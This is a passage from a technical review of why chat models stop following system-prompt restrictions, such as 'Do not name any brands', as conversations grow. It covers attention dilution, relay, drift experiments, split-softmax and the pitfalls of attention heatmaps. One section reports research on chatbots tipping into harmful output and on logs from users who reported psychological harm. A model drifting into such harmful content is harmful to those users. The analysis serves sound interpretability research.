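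That peak covers a single token, so it can't explain a preference for a whole 30-token question. It is also a measure of the token's total influence, not its attention weight. Chowdhury found that the peak had spread to earlier tokens in the trained model, which suggests that a broader preference for recent text comes from training.

Training text can teach a model to attend more to recent tokens. Earlier work cited by Xiang found that the statistical dependence between words in natural text declines with distance, so nearby words usually help most in predicting the next one. In Pythia-160m, attention in the first layer stayed close to uniform for the first 1,000 training steps, about 2 billion tokens, but was strongly biased towards recent tokens by step 4,000. The model used RoPE from the beginning, so the position encoding alone didn't create the bias.

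Wu and colleagues tested the role of training data in very small networks that contained only attention layers and a simple classifier. Each input listed eight labeled items and then a query item, and the network had to give the label of the item that matched the query. To measure bias, they put the same item at two positions and compared accuracy with the correct label at each position.

When the match was equally likely to be anywhere during training, deeper networks favoured the start of the list. Both kinds of position encoding shifted the preference towards the end, the distance penalty more strongly than RoPE. When the match was always the first or the last item, two-layer networks with RoPE learned to favour both ends, while networks without a position encoding learned to favour only the start. In this setting, the training data made it useful to favour recent items, and the position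 encoding made it possible. It is unclear whether this is also true of large chat models, since these networks handled lists of eight items and had one head per layer.

**Relevance to the latest request** can produce the same attention pattern without any positional preference. When the model starts its reply, the hidden state at that position already reflects the question about phones, so its queries are likely to match keys from text about phones, most of which is in the latest turn. A researcher could separate relevance from position by having the user describe several phones in turn 2, talk about other things, and end with "Which should I buy?" Much of the attention should return to turn 2 if relevance drives the weights, but stay on the final question if only position does.

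Xiang has some indirect evidence that the relevance of recent text matters. In the deeper layers of trained Pythia models, the trace of a prompt faded faster when followed by coherent text than by the same kind of text with its sentences shuffled. Sentence order made almost no difference in an untrained model. Xiang suggests that coherent text gives the deeper layers relevant recent content to attend to, which displaces the prompt, but hasn't tested this explanation.

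### When the added text pulls towards the lapse

The dilution calculation ignores the content of later text. Neil Johnson and Frank Yingjie Huo, two physicists at George Washington University, have modelled the effect of that content. Live Science's *Simple math can predict when AI is about to go rogue* reports that they published a formula for when a chatbot switches from desirable to undesirable answers in the journal *Patterns* in October 2026. *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (Johnson and Huo, 2026) derives such a formula from a single attention head. The paper is about harmful or false content, but the derivation works for any two competing kinds of output, such as phone advice without brands (vector *f*) and phone advice with brands (vector *b*).

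The head takes an average of the vectors in the text so far, weighted by attention. The next piece of output is of whichever kind has the larger dot product with that average. Suppose the conversation favours brand-free advice at first. Each brand-free sentence then joins the text and changes the average. If *f·b* is larger than *f·f*, every such sentence pulls the average slightly towards brands, and the output switches after *n*\* sentences:

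$$n^*=\frac{\sum_i\left(p_i\cdot f-p_i\cdot b\right)e^{p_i\cdot f}}{\left(f\cdot b-f\cdot f\right)e^{f\cdot f}}$$

The $p_i$ are the passages already in the conversation. The formula rounds the result up and sets a scaling constant to 1 for simplicity. The numerator is the pull of the existing conversation towards brand-free advice, and the denominator is the opposing pull of each new sentence. A restriction stated once adds one fixed term to the numerator, while the total opposing pull grows with every new sentence.

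In an example using Johnson and Huo's illustrative two-dimensional vectors, the conversation consists of two passages at (0.4, −0.3), with *f* = (0.8, 0) and *b* = (0.9, 0.5). The output switches after two brand-free sentences. Adding two passages that lean towards brands, at (0.2, 0.2), makes it switch after one sentence, while adding two that lean away, at (−0.2, −0.2), delays the switch until after four. So the model predicts that intervening turns of the same length can hasten or delay a lapse, depending on their content.

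The condition that *f·b* exceeds *f·f* is demanding because it requires *b* to be a longer vector than *f*. If it fails, brand-free answers reinforce each other and the switch never happens. Anyone applying the model to a restriction would first have to show that the condition holds for that restriction.

*Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior* (Johnson and Huo, 2026) tested a version of the formula on seven models with up to 12 billion parameters. The formula correctly predicted whether the switch would be immediate or delayed in 19 of 21 cases. Johnson and Huo compare this with a 50% chance of guessing right, which overstates the formula's advantage because most switches were immediate. In their earlier test on six small models, the formula was right in 16 of 18 cases, while always answering "immediate" would have been right in 13. The prompts were single questions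 such as "Is the Earth flat?", so none of these cases involved a standing restriction.

Johnson and Huo also analysed 207,443 chatbot messages from the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm. The share of earlier content that was undesirable was the strongest predictor of another undesirable message, with an odds ratio of 4.7. An undesirable user message immediately before had an odds ratio of 2.7, and conversation length had essentially no effect (1.04). Johnson and Huo take this as evidence against explanations based on length or recency alone. The ranking is weaker evidence than it looks, because the first predictor is a proportion and the second is a yes-or-no variable, so they are on different scales. Undesirable content could also persist because a user keeps returning to the same subject. The logs contain no attention weights, but the finding on length is another reason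 to test the content of the intervening turns as well as their number.

### Relay

The calculations so far have counted only the attention weight from the current token directly to the restriction. In a model with many layers, information about the restriction can also reach the current token indirectly, through other tokens, which is called relay. Suppose a token in the model's first reply attends to "Do not name any brands" in layer 3, which adds information about the rule to that token's hidden state. In layer 10, the first token of the answer about phones attends to that reply token and picks up some of this information, even though the layer 10 head gives the rule itself no weight.

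Two layers with uniform attention are enough to see how large the effect could be. In the first layer, the token at position *k* gives the 10-token restriction a share of 10/*k*. Tokens soon after the restriction absorb a lot of it, because it makes up much of the text at that point: the share is 17% at position 60. In the second layer, the final token gives every earlier token a weight of 1/*n*. Adding up both routes for a restriction at the start of the conversation gives

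$$\underbrace{\frac{P}{n}}_{\text{direct}}+\underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=P+1}^{n}\frac{P}{k}}_{\text{relay}}\;\approx\;\frac{P}{n}\left(1+\ln\frac{n}{P}\right)$$

Between 500 and 4,000 tokens, the direct part falls from 2% to 0.25% and the relayed part falls from 7.7% to about 1.5%. The relayed part therefore shrinks more slowly as the conversation grows. Xiang proves that each further layer can slow the decline by at most one more factor of the logarithm of the length, as long as the range of logits stays bounded. These sums only count routes through the network, so they don't show that the intermediate tokens preserve the rule in a form the model can use.

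Indirect routes, in which later tokens pass on information from earlier ones, favour text near the beginning because more tokens come after it. Wu and colleagues prove that in a simplified transformer made only of attention layers, all influence eventually collapses onto the first token as layers are added. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) points out that large modern transformers don't show this collapse, and explains the difference by including the part of each hidden state that carries over unchanged from layer to layer. Even without the collapse, indirect routes favour a rule in the first message, which partly offsets the disadvantage of its distance.

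Some models depend on relay by design. In a sliding-window layer, each token can only attend to a fixed number of preceding tokens. With a window of 500, the phone question can't attend to a restriction 4,000 tokens back, so the restriction's direct share of attention is zero. Wu and colleagues show that information can still travel from window to window, one step per layer, so the restriction would need at least eight layers to reach the phone question.

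How much trained models rely on relay is less clear. Xiang measured how much of a prompt's effect remained in the deeper layers of Pythia-160m. Relay accounted for most of that remaining effect before training and roughly half afterward, though in the trained model the direct and relayed parts partly cancelled each other out. Pythia was not trained as a chat assistant, and a model trained to follow system prompts might relay instructions more effectively.

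Earlier replies can also help maintain a rule. If the user asked for answers in French, each French reply makes another more likely, even if no trace of the original request remains in the hidden states. Earlier replies do much less to maintain a rule like "Do not name any brands". If the conversation between that rule and the phone question was about gardening and train times, the replies would look the same whether or not the user had forbidden brand names.

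## What have attention maps of long conversations shown?

Published maps of long conversations generally show that an early passage gets a smaller share of attention as the conversation grows. They don't show that this makes a model break a restriction, because the researchers didn't measure attention to a restriction and compliance with it in the same conversations. Most of the maps also cover only one small open model and either few heads or few conversations. Li and colleagues are the main source of the idea that declining attention leads models to break restrictions, and their experiments are still the most detailed.

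### The original drift experiment

Li and colleagues had two copies of the same chatbot talk to each other. One copy played the user and the other was the assistant under test, each with its own system prompt. The user copy opened with a stock question, such as "What's your take on celebrity culture?", and the conversation ran for eight rounds of one message from each side, or 16 turns.

To measure compliance in a given round, the researchers replaced the user's message with a fixed probe question. For the system prompt "Always reply in French", the probe was "What do you do in London as a tourist?", and a program estimated the probability that the answer was in French. For a prompt that required constant joy, the probe was a question about the assistant's most disappointing experience, and a program rated the mood of the answer. All scores ran from 0 to 1. Using the same probe in every round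 avoids a problem with ordinary conversations, where later questions may make a rule harder to follow than earlier ones do.

The benchmark has 100 system prompts of five kinds: multiple-choice answers, a character to play, a format for the answer, facts to memorise and a language to speak. Over 200 conversations with randomly paired prompts, Llama 2 70B Chat's average score fell substantially within the eight rounds. GPT-3.5 followed its prompt better, but its score still fell by 10%. Eight rounds are too few to tell whether the decline continues. *Drift No More?* (2025), which used rewriting tasks and a benchmark with simulated users, found that drift levelled off.

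The assistant also began to follow the other copy's system prompt. For example, an assistant instructed only to reply in French might gradually become more joyful if the user copy had been instructed to be joyful. The assistant's input included the user copy's messages but not its prompt, so the assistant must have picked up the behaviour from those messages. Lower attention to its own prompt might make the assistant fall back on its default behaviour, but would not by itself make it follow the other copy's prompt.

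Li and colleagues also ran conversations in which the copy of the model playing the user had no system prompt. They concluded that the second prompt was not responsible for the drift. This rules out a competing prompt as the only cause, but the assistant could still have been imitating the user's messages and its own earlier replies.

### Attention to the system prompt fell in steps

To measure attention, Li and colleagues generated 12 conversations and tracked the system prompt's share of attention at every token the assistant wrote. They plotted only one of Llama 2 7B's 1,024 heads, the 11th in layer 24, and gave no reason for choosing it.

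The system prompt's share of attention stayed almost constant while the assistant wrote a reply, then dropped sharply before the next reply. Li and colleagues point out that uniform attention would not produce this pattern. If the system prompt had 30 tokens and each message had 150, the prompt's share in a head that weights every token equally would fall from 17% to 9% during the assistant's first reply, because the reply adds tokens. It would then fall to 6% during the user's next message. During the eighth reply, it would fall only from 1.3% to 1.2%, which would look flat on most plots. The two patterns are therefore easiest to tell apart in the early replies.

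A smooth preference for nearby tokens doesn't explain the steps either, because the system prompt also gets further away with every token of a reply. The steps seem to depend on something that changes between replies, such as the content of the user's new message or the markers around it. Li and colleagues suggest that a user brings in text unlike what the model would have produced. But in their experiment, a copy of the same model wrote the user's messages, so the difference may have been fairly small.

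Xiang attributes the same drift to dilution as the context grows, not to any particular pattern of dialogue. That explanation fits the overall decline but not the plateaus. Attention in other heads may decline more smoothly, but we can't tell from a plot of one head.

A larger problem is that the attention results are hard to connect to the drift results, because the two come from models of different sizes and different sets of conversations. The attention plot may not come from a chat model, because its caption names LLaMA2-7B, which is an appendix's name for the version before chat training. Besides attention and compliance, many other things change steadily over a conversation, including the number of earlier replies the model could imitate. Comparing conversations at the same round would be more informative, since it would show whether those with the lowest attention to the prompt also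 had the most violations.

### The cone argument

Li and colleagues offer a geometric explanation for the steps, based on earlier findings that the vectors inside a neural network tend to point in similar directions and so lie in a narrow cone. A convex cone is a set of vectors that contains every sum and every positive multiple of its members.

The argument has two parts:

- **While the assistant writes:** Suppose the system prompt's vectors lie in a cone, and that the matrices that turn a token's hidden state into a head's output keep vectors inside it. Attention weights are always positive, so a head's output is a positive mixture of vectors in the cone and must lie in the cone too. The same holds layer after layer and token after token, so the assistant's own text never leaves the cone. (The proof allows for small deviations.)
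- **When the user writes:** The user's tokens can point in new directions. The cone has to widen to include them, and the system prompt's original cone becomes a smaller part of the whole. Li and colleagues treat this fraction as a counterpart to the prompt's attention share.

The proof leaves out the feed-forward layers and the rescaling of vectors between layers. More seriously, it doesn't determine attention weights, because it restricts what heads do with values but doesn't restrict queries or keys. A head with equal logits for all tokens satisfies every condition, yet the share of its attention on the system prompt falls during each reply, from 17% to 9% in the example above. So the theorem doesn't imply the plateau it is supposed to explain.

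One of the results for user messages, the number of random user tokens after which the cone almost certainly fills the entire space, also has little bearing on real conversations. Filling a space of *D* dimensions takes at least *D* + 1 vectors, and Llama 2 70B Chat has 8,192 dimensions but a context window of only 4,096 tokens. Another result covers cones that widen only partly. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they compared the cones without tracking how the vectors are distributed inside them. The argument is probably best taken as an intuition for why text from outside the model might matter more than text the model generates.

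### Split-softmax

If too little attention to the prompt causes the drift, forcing the model to attend to it more should help. Split-softmax, the method that Li and colleagues propose, does this in every attention head without any retraining. Let $S_t$ be the system prompt's attention share at token *t*, and let the prompt be the first *P* tokens. The method replaces each weight $\alpha_{t,i}$ with

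$$\alpha'_{t,i}=\begin{cases}\dfrac{S_t^{\,k}}{S_t}\,\alpha_{t,i} & \text{if } i\le P\\[8pt]\dfrac{1-S_t^{\,k}}{1-S_t}\,\alpha_{t,i} & \text{if } i>P\end{cases}\qquad 0\le k\le 1$$

The prompt's new share is $S_t^{\,k}$, and the weights still sum to 1. With *k* = 1 nothing changes, and smaller values give a stronger boost. With *k* = 0.5, a share of 25% becomes 50% and a share of 1% becomes 10%, so the boost is proportionally largest where the prompt gets the least attention. The ratios between tokens' weights stay the same within the prompt and within the rest of the conversation.

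Li and colleagues compared split-softmax with two other methods:

- **System prompt repetition** inserts the system prompt again before a user message, with a set probability.
- **Classifier-free guidance** runs the model with and without the system prompt and exaggerates the difference between the two sets of next-token probabilities. It leaves the attention weights alone.

All three methods can make a model worse at other tasks. To measure this, the researchers inserted questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, into the fourth turn of conversations. They varied the strength of each method and compared compliance at equal drops in MMLU score. The test used Llama 2 70B Chat with five of the 100 system prompts, one of each kind, in all twenty ordered pairs.

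Stronger settings improved compliance and lowered MMLU scores for all three methods. At a given loss on MMLU, split-softmax generally did as well as the others or better. It matched repetition without using space in the context window, and it could reach higher compliance than repetition at a larger loss on MMLU. The boost applies to all heads, including those unrelated to the instruction, which may partly explain the loss.

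The results by round fit the attention explanation less well. When the three methods lowered MMLU scores by about the same amount, guidance did very well in the first round but not in later ones. Split-softmax did better than repetition in early rounds and worse in later ones. If a shrinking attention share were the only cause, split-softmax should have had its greatest advantage in the later rounds, where the share is lowest and the boost is proportionally largest.

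This comparison doesn't refute the attention explanation, because repetition affects attention too. A fresh copy of "Always reply in French" adds tokens that state the rule and puts them close to the next reply, so heads that favour recent text will give it more weight. But the model also processes the new copy after the earlier conversation, so the copy's hidden states can reflect that conversation, while those of the original prompt can't. The later advantage could come from any of these differences.

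Split-softmax is the only part of the paper that changes attention and then measures compliance, so it is better evidence about cause than the plot is. It shows that extra attention to the prompt can improve compliance, but not that lost attention caused the drift. A large enough boost could also offset another cause, such as imitation of earlier messages. Later experiments have tested this kind of boost with better controls.

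### Later maps

Three later studies mapped attention in other long conversations. *MARS-Bench* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) tested models on live commentary from basketball and ice hockey games, spread over about 33 turns. Pang and colleagues trained a model to copy out relevant earlier turns before answering, a method they call Self-Recall Thinking. Wan and colleagues studied models that act step by step in simulated environments.

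| Study | Model | Heads and layers | Other averaging | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | One head in layer 24 | None within a reply | 12 |
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | All heads, top four layers | Over all tokens of the answer | Number not given; one example shown |
| Pang and colleagues | Based on Qwen2.5-7B | Average over layers; heads not specified | From answer tokens to earlier turns, normalised by row | Number not given; synthetic dialogues |
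| Wan and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | All heads, final layer | Over all tokens of the output | Runs in eight environments |

The maps average such different things that their numbers aren't comparable, and averaging can hide what individual heads do. Some of the maps would also be hard to reproduce because details are missing.

**Special tokens.** Yang and colleagues presented the same game commentary as 1, 10 or 20 turns and asked for Kevin Durant's shooting statistics. As the number of turns rose, attention to one relevant line, about a shot he missed, fell from 0.000714 to 0.000519 and then to 0.000274, a 2.6-fold drop. They attribute this to the special tokens that separate messages, which rose from 4 in a single-turn version to 85 in the 20-turn version and, they argue, act as attention sinks that leave less attention for the commentary.

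The number of added markers can't explain the drop by itself. If all tokens got equal weight, 81 tokens added to a text of 1,500 would take about 5% of the attention. To cause a 2.6-fold drop while everything else kept its relative weights, the added text would have to take 62%. Attention sinks can take that much, but Yang and colleagues don't report the markers' total share.

Something besides the markers may also have changed. Qwen's chat template opens and closes each message with a marker, so 85 markers correspond to about 42 messages, or two per turn. The 20-turn version probably contained replies from the model as well as the commentary, and those replies would compete for attention too. The model also credited Durant with 19 points in one version and 11 in the other two. Since the measure averages over all tokens of the answer, the different answers could account for part of the change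 in attention.

The accuracy results only partly support the idea that splitting text into turns hurts performance. Yang and colleagues tested 26 models on one long message and on a multi-turn version of the same content. Eighteen did worse on the multi-turn version, including OpenAI's o1, which fell from 81% to 63%. The other eight did better, including Qwen2.5-72B, a larger model from the same family as the one in the attention maps, which wasn't itself among the 26. The maps also concern a fact in the commentary, so they don't show how attention to a standing restriction changes, although the benchmark includes a separate test of formatting rules.

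Pang and colleagues compared attention when the model answered directly and when it first copied the relevant earlier turns word for word into its reasoning. They report that attention to any single earlier turn falls as a dialogue gets longer, and that copying focuses attention on the recalled fact.

Dilution predicts the first finding, which should appear in conversations where the model answers correctly as well as in those where it fails. The second comparison changes the text as well as the attention. The copy puts the fact right before the answer and doubles the number of tokens that state it, much as repeating a system prompt does. If the answers improve, the added text may be as responsible as any change in how the model distributes attention over the original conversation.

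The remaining errors, which Pang and colleagues sorted by type at four dialogue lengths, are more informative than the map. The share due to a missing recall rose from 23.5% of errors at 8 turns to 35.9% at 32 turns, which fits the idea that early information gets harder to find. But at every length, the largest group was errors in which the model recalled the right earlier text and still answered incorrectly (56.1% of errors at 8 turns and 38.8% at 32). These are shares of all errors, so they don't show how often each type occurred.

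In the attention maps by Wan and colleagues, attention to the model's own earlier replies rose steadily as the context grew, while attention to the user's inputs stayed about level and attention to the system prompt fell. This complicates the idea that attention simply moves to the user's latest message. A longer context contains more replies, which explains some of the increase in attention to them, but it also contains more user inputs.

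Attention within the earlier replies followed a diagonal pattern. For example, when the model wrote the tenth token of a new reply, it attended disproportionately to tokens around the tenth position of previous replies. This pattern would be expected if the model were copying the form of its earlier replies. The categories don't separate the latest turn from older ones, so the maps can't show whether recent turns gained more attention than older turns did.

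Wan and colleagues also tried clearing most of the history at intervals. Attention along the diagonal fell by 7% and attention to the system prompt rose. Qwen3-8B's average score across the eight environments was 68.9 with this method and 54.4 with the full history. Clearing the history removes both the old replies and the attention to them, so the model may have done better simply because it had less to copy.

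### "Attention drift" without attention weights

Hong and colleagues attribute forgotten instructions to attention drift, which they define as a gradual shift of the model's focus from global instructions to locally relevant content. Their evidence is an adherence score from a program that checks whether replies follow the rule, and they don't measure attention itself.

Two other parts of the paper are easy to mistake for attention measurements. One is a "turn-level attention score", which measures how similar a compressed version of the user's new message is to compressed versions of the model's earlier replies. Rhea, the system that Hong and colleagues propose, uses this score to decide which old turns to keep in full, compress or delete. The other is a heatmap whose cells show adherence scores for different settings of the thresholds used in that decision.

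Rhea also stores lasting instructions separately and always puts them at the start of the input. With Mistral 7B, this raised the adherence score from 5.76 to 8.18, apparently out of 10. Without the separate store, the score fell to 1.95. Hong and colleagues explain that the retrieval step discards a rule like "start with O" because it has little in common with a question about sports. The model then fails because the rule is no longer in its input, which is a different problem from paying little attention to a rule that is there.

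A version of Rhea that kept all of the model's earlier replies scored 6.63 for adherence, and one that discarded them all scored 7.89. Discarding replies reduces dilution, but it also removes rule-breaking examples that the model could imitate, so adherence scores alone can't identify the cause of the improvement. Attention weights might have helped to separate the two explanations, and they were available because Mistral 7B is an open model.

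Some papers that do measure attention contain similar errors. Li and colleagues compared Llama 2 7B before and after chat training and found that the system prompt got a larger share of attention afterwards. They write that the training "indeed helps in combating instruction drift", but their comparison includes no compliance scores. In their conclusion, they attribute drift to a mismatch between how models learn and how people use them, a different kind of cause that they also didn't test. Yang and colleagues write in their abstract that sinks "lead to" worse performance, but their appendix describes sinks only as a potential contributor. Pang and colleagues attribute accuracy gains in some models to better "attention allocation", but they used those models only through commercial interfaces, where they could measure accuracy and speed but not attention.

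Discussions of this topic would be clearer if they used "attention" only for measured weights, called a fall in compliance with instructions "instruction drift", and stated separately any claim that one caused the other.

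## What does an attention heatmap leave out?

An attention weight is one of several things that determine how much an earlier message affects an answer. A heatmap of the phone conversation would show how strongly each head attended to "Do not name any brands" as the model began its answer. It would not show what information those tokens already held, what the head took from them, or what later layers did with the result. Averaging or summing the weights can hide more, and in many current models most layers have no attention weights to plot.

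### What a token passes on

A head multiplies each weight by a value vector, so a token with a small weight can contribute more than one with a large weight if its value vector is long enough. Here is an invented head at the start of the phone answer, with each passage treated as a single token.

| Passage | Weight | Length of value vector | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening token (an attention sink) | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
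| Latest turn | 0.17 | 1 | 0.17 |
| Restriction | 0.03 | 8 | 0.24 |

A heatmap of this head would show the opening token as bright, the latest turn as dim and the rule about brands as almost black, but their contributions to the head's output are in the opposite order. Someone looking at the map would conclude that the rule had almost no effect on the output, when it contributed the most.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the contribution instead of the weight alone. When a head updates token *i*, the contribution of token *j* is

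$$\alpha_{i,j}\,\lVert f(x_j)\rVert$$

where $f(x_j)$ is the value vector after the head's output matrix has transformed it, and the double bars stand for its length, or norm. They applied this to BERT, a language model from 2018 that reads text in both directions, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. The separator tokens that mark the end of a paragraph got very large weights but contributed little, because their vectors were short. The weight and the norm had a rank correlation of −0.69 for separators and −0.25 for commas and periods. For ordinary words it was close to zero (−0.06).

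Including norms probably doesn't often reverse the order of two ordinary passages, at least in BERT. In an average head, the standard deviation of the norm was 22% of its mean, and a difference of that size would leave a weight of 0.17 well ahead of one of 0.03. The eightfold difference in the table is possible but unusual, since norms in BERT's most variable head ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. The main benefit of including norms is that separators, punctuation and sinks no longer look important. A plot of weights can't show whether chat models give instructions unusually long value vectors.

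The direction of a contribution matters as well as its length. Two contributions of 0.24 that point in opposite directions cancel out. If the restriction's contribution is at an angle of 80 degrees to the direction that makes brand names less likely, only 0.04 of its 0.24 lies in that direction. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) gives an example from a trained model, involving the opposite of "large". Several heads attended to an earlier position that held information about "large", and their value and output matrices turned it into a representation of "small". A heatmap would show which position these heads attended to, but not that their output represented the opposite of the information there.

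### Attention sinks

The opening token in the table stands for an attention sink, which dominates most real maps. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term for tokens, usually the first few, that get a lot of attention regardless of their meaning. When Llama 2 13B predicted the text of a book with only the latest 1,024 tokens in memory, its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 5,158. Keeping the book's first four tokens and the latest 1,020 reduced it to 5.40. Replacing those four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so the model needed some tokens at the start of the text, but which tokens they were made little difference.

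Their explanation is that a head's weights must sum to 1 even when no earlier token is relevant, and the first tokens are a convenient place for the excess because all later tokens can attend to them. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) found support for this in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*. They trained models of up to a billion parameters with an attention function whose weights don't have to sum to 1, and no sinks formed. They also found that the first token in Llama 3 8B has unusually short key and value vectors. It still attracts attention because its key points in nearly the same direction as other tokens' queries, but it contributes little because its value vector is short.

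In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) suggest why an attention sink such as the first token might be useful. Each layer of attention mixes information between tokens, and after many layers the tokens' hidden states could become too similar to tell apart. A head that puts its weight on a sink adds almost nothing, which slows the mixing. In Gemma 7B, changing one word of a text from "greatest" to "best" affected other tokens' hidden states much more when the opening token had been removed.

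Sinks are common enough to distort almost any map of a conversation. In Llama 3.1 405B, 78% of heads gave the first token at least 80% of their attention on average, compared with 46% in the 8B version. Chat training doesn't remove sinks. Gu and colleagues found that 99.0% of heads in the base version of Llama 3 8B gave the first token more than 30% of their attention, compared with 98.9% in the chat version. The texts they used were only 64 tokens long, and the proportion tended to fall in longer ones.

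This causes several errors when people read a map:

- **Colour scales.** If the brightest cell is 0.80, a restriction at 0.03 has 4% of full brightness. Halving its share would take it to 2%, a difference that few readers would notice.
- **Changes in the sink.** If the sink's weight rises from 0.80 to 0.90, every other token's weight falls by half. The restriction would seem to lose attention although the head's preferences among the other tokens hadn't changed.
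- **Grouping.** In many conversations the first token is part of the system prompt or comes just before it. A map that counts a sink of 0.80 together with an instruction at 0.03 shows 0.83 for the system prompt, nearly all of which has nothing to do with the instruction.
- **Removal.** Leaving out the sink and rescaling the rest turns 0.17 and 0.03 into 0.85 and 0.15. A head that was mostly inactive now seems to concentrate on the latest turn.

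The grouping problem could also affect split-softmax, Li and colleagues' method of boosting the system prompt, because it treats the first *P* tokens as the prompt. If a head gives 0.80 of its attention to a sink among those tokens and 0.03 to an instruction, setting *k* = 0.5 raises their combined share from 0.83 to 0.91, but the instruction's share rises only from 0.030 to 0.033.

In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) measured how attention falls with distance, averaged over all heads and layers. In Llama 3.2 1B, a token 95 positions back got 87% less attention than one 5 positions back. A token 100 positions back seemed to get 3.7 times as much as the one 5 positions back, but this result was distorted because some of the tokens sampled at that distance were the first in the text. They excluded that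 distance from their analysis. A restriction at the very start of a conversation could look just as prominent for the same reason.

Subtracting all sinks isn't safe either, because some of them carry information. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) studied transformers that process images and found two kinds of sink that look the same on a map. One kind had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length, and setting them to zero changed little. The other had vectors of normal length and passed the same information to many positions, so removing its contribution changed the result. In a chat model, information only flows forward, so an opening token that comes before the restriction can't carry information about it, but a marker between two later turns could. Even measuring attention to such markers precisely wouldn't show whether they were wasting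 attention or passing on the restriction. Xiang also found that sinks make raw weights a poor guide to how much influence a prompt retains.

### A late layer's columns don't stand for words

In a heatmap of layer 20, a bright column over the latest turn may come from a head that gets the restriction from that turn's tokens, because earlier layers can relay it there. The heatmap of a single layer can't show this.

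Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways to trace attention back to the original tokens. Both start by averaging the heads in each layer. Because a token's hidden state carries over from layer to layer, they then mix the averaged weights $W$ with an identity matrix $I$, which stands for each token keeping what it already has:

$$A=0.5\,W+0.5\,I$$

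**Attention rollout** treats each entry of *A* as the proportion of information that moves from one position to another. It multiplies the entries along every path from a late position to an original token and adds the products, which in practice means multiplying the matrices of successive layers. **Attention flow** treats the entries as pipe capacities and calculates the maximum amount that can pass through the network, where each path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe.

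An invented two-layer model has three tokens: the restriction, a token from an earlier reply, and the final token. In layer 1, the reply token attends to the restriction with weight 0.40, and the final token attends to it with weight 0.01. In layer 2, the final token's weights are 0.50 on the reply token, 0.01 on the restriction and 0.49 on itself. A heatmap of layer 2 shows the restriction at 0.01. After the mixing step, the path through the reply token has entries of 0.25 and 0.20, which rollout multiplies to get 0.05. Adding the other two paths brings the rollout total to 0.059. Flow gives about 0.21, because the path through the reply token can carry up to 0.20. All three measures use the same attention weights, but the largest value is about 20 times the smallest.

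Abnar and Zuidema tested raw attention, rollout and flow on a small six-layer model that predicted whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They blanked out each word in turn, measured how much the prediction changed, and compared these changes with each method's scores over 2,000 sentences. In the final layer, the average rank correlation was 0.29 for raw attention, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. In the middle layers, the correlation for raw attention was close to zero or slightly negative. Rollout and flow had a much smaller advantage in a model trained to classify the sentiment of sentences. In that model, no method had a correlation above 0.14 with a second measure of importance, based on gradients.

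Neither method fully corrects the heatmap of a long conversation. Both ignore value vectors and feed-forward layers, and both assume an equal split between old and new information. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) notes that rollout describes propagation under its own approximation, not how the hidden states actually change. Abnar and Zuidema used models without a causal mask, in which every token can attend to every other. They warn that in models where tokens can't attend to later ones, both methods will favour the earliest tokens unless corrected.

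Sinks make this much worse. Suppose every layer puts 80% of its attention on the first token. After the mixing step, each layer moves at least 40% of the remaining rollout weight to that token. After ten layers, the first token has over 99% of the rollout, even if its value vectors are almost zero.

*AtMan* (2023) tried rollout on a generative model and found large artefacts at the end of the image portion of the input. On a question-answering dataset, rollout had an average precision of 23.1, compared with 73.7 for the paper's own method, which changes the attention to each part of the input and measures the effect. Flow required too much computation to test. Its computation grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, so the 4,000-token phone conversation would take 100 million times as much as a 40-token sentence.

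### Averages over heads, layers and tokens

Averaging across heads can hide the one head that matters. Suppose a single head in a model with 1,024 heads gives the restriction a weight of 0.90, and each of the others gives it 0.001. The average is 0.0019. If that head stops attending to the restriction, the average falls to 0.0010, and both values look black on a heatmap.

The average can also fall when nothing important has changed. If the other 1,023 heads drop from 0.002 to 0.001 while the important head stays at 0.90, the average falls by about a third. A researcher who saw this drop in a failed conversation might blame the failure on reduced attention to the rule, even though the only head that used the rule attended to it as strongly as before.

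In the first layer of Gemma 7B, Barbero and colleagues examined a head that attends strongly to the previous token if it is an apostrophe and otherwise puts its weight on the first token. The value vector was longest at the apostrophe and shortest at the first token, so the head contributes a lot when the previous token is an apostrophe and almost nothing otherwise. If a similar head attends to rules about brands only when a brand name is about to appear, it might give the restriction an attention weight of 0.90 at one token of a 200-token answer, which averages to 0.0045 over the whole answer. A map that covers only the first token of the answer would miss this attention unless the answer began with the brand.

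Attention patterns also differ between layers. Xiao and colleagues found that in Llama 2 7B, the first two layers favour recent tokens and later layers mostly attend to the first token. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) found the same change around layer 2, where the length of the first token's hidden state also rises sharply. A heatmap averaged over all layers combines these patterns, so its brightness over recent turns may come partly from a few early layers that deal with neighbouring words.

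Dangal and Shakya used entropy to measure how widely the heads in each layer spread their attention. In OPT-1.3B, a 24-layer model, entropy fell across the layers from 3.91 to 0.79 nats, roughly the difference between spreading attention evenly over 50 tokens and over two. When a heatmap averages such layers, one layer's widely spread attention can hide another's focus on a few tokens.

Plotting a single head avoids averaging, but with 1,024 heads to choose from, researchers can easily find one that fits almost any explanation. The plot is more convincing if they chose the head before seeing the results, or had evidence from other conversations that it affects compliance.

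### Long and short passages

Ranking passages by total attention instead of average attention per token can reverse their order, as in the earlier example of a six-token restriction and a 300-token reply. The same choice can also reverse a trend, as it might if that conversation grew from 500 to 4,000 tokens and the model's replies grew with it.

| Passage | Length in tokens | Total share | Share per token |
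|---|---|---|---|
| Restriction, early | 6 | 0.030 | 0.0050 |
| Restriction, late | 6 | 0.015 | 0.0025 |
| Model's replies, early | 300 | 0.150 | 0.0005 |
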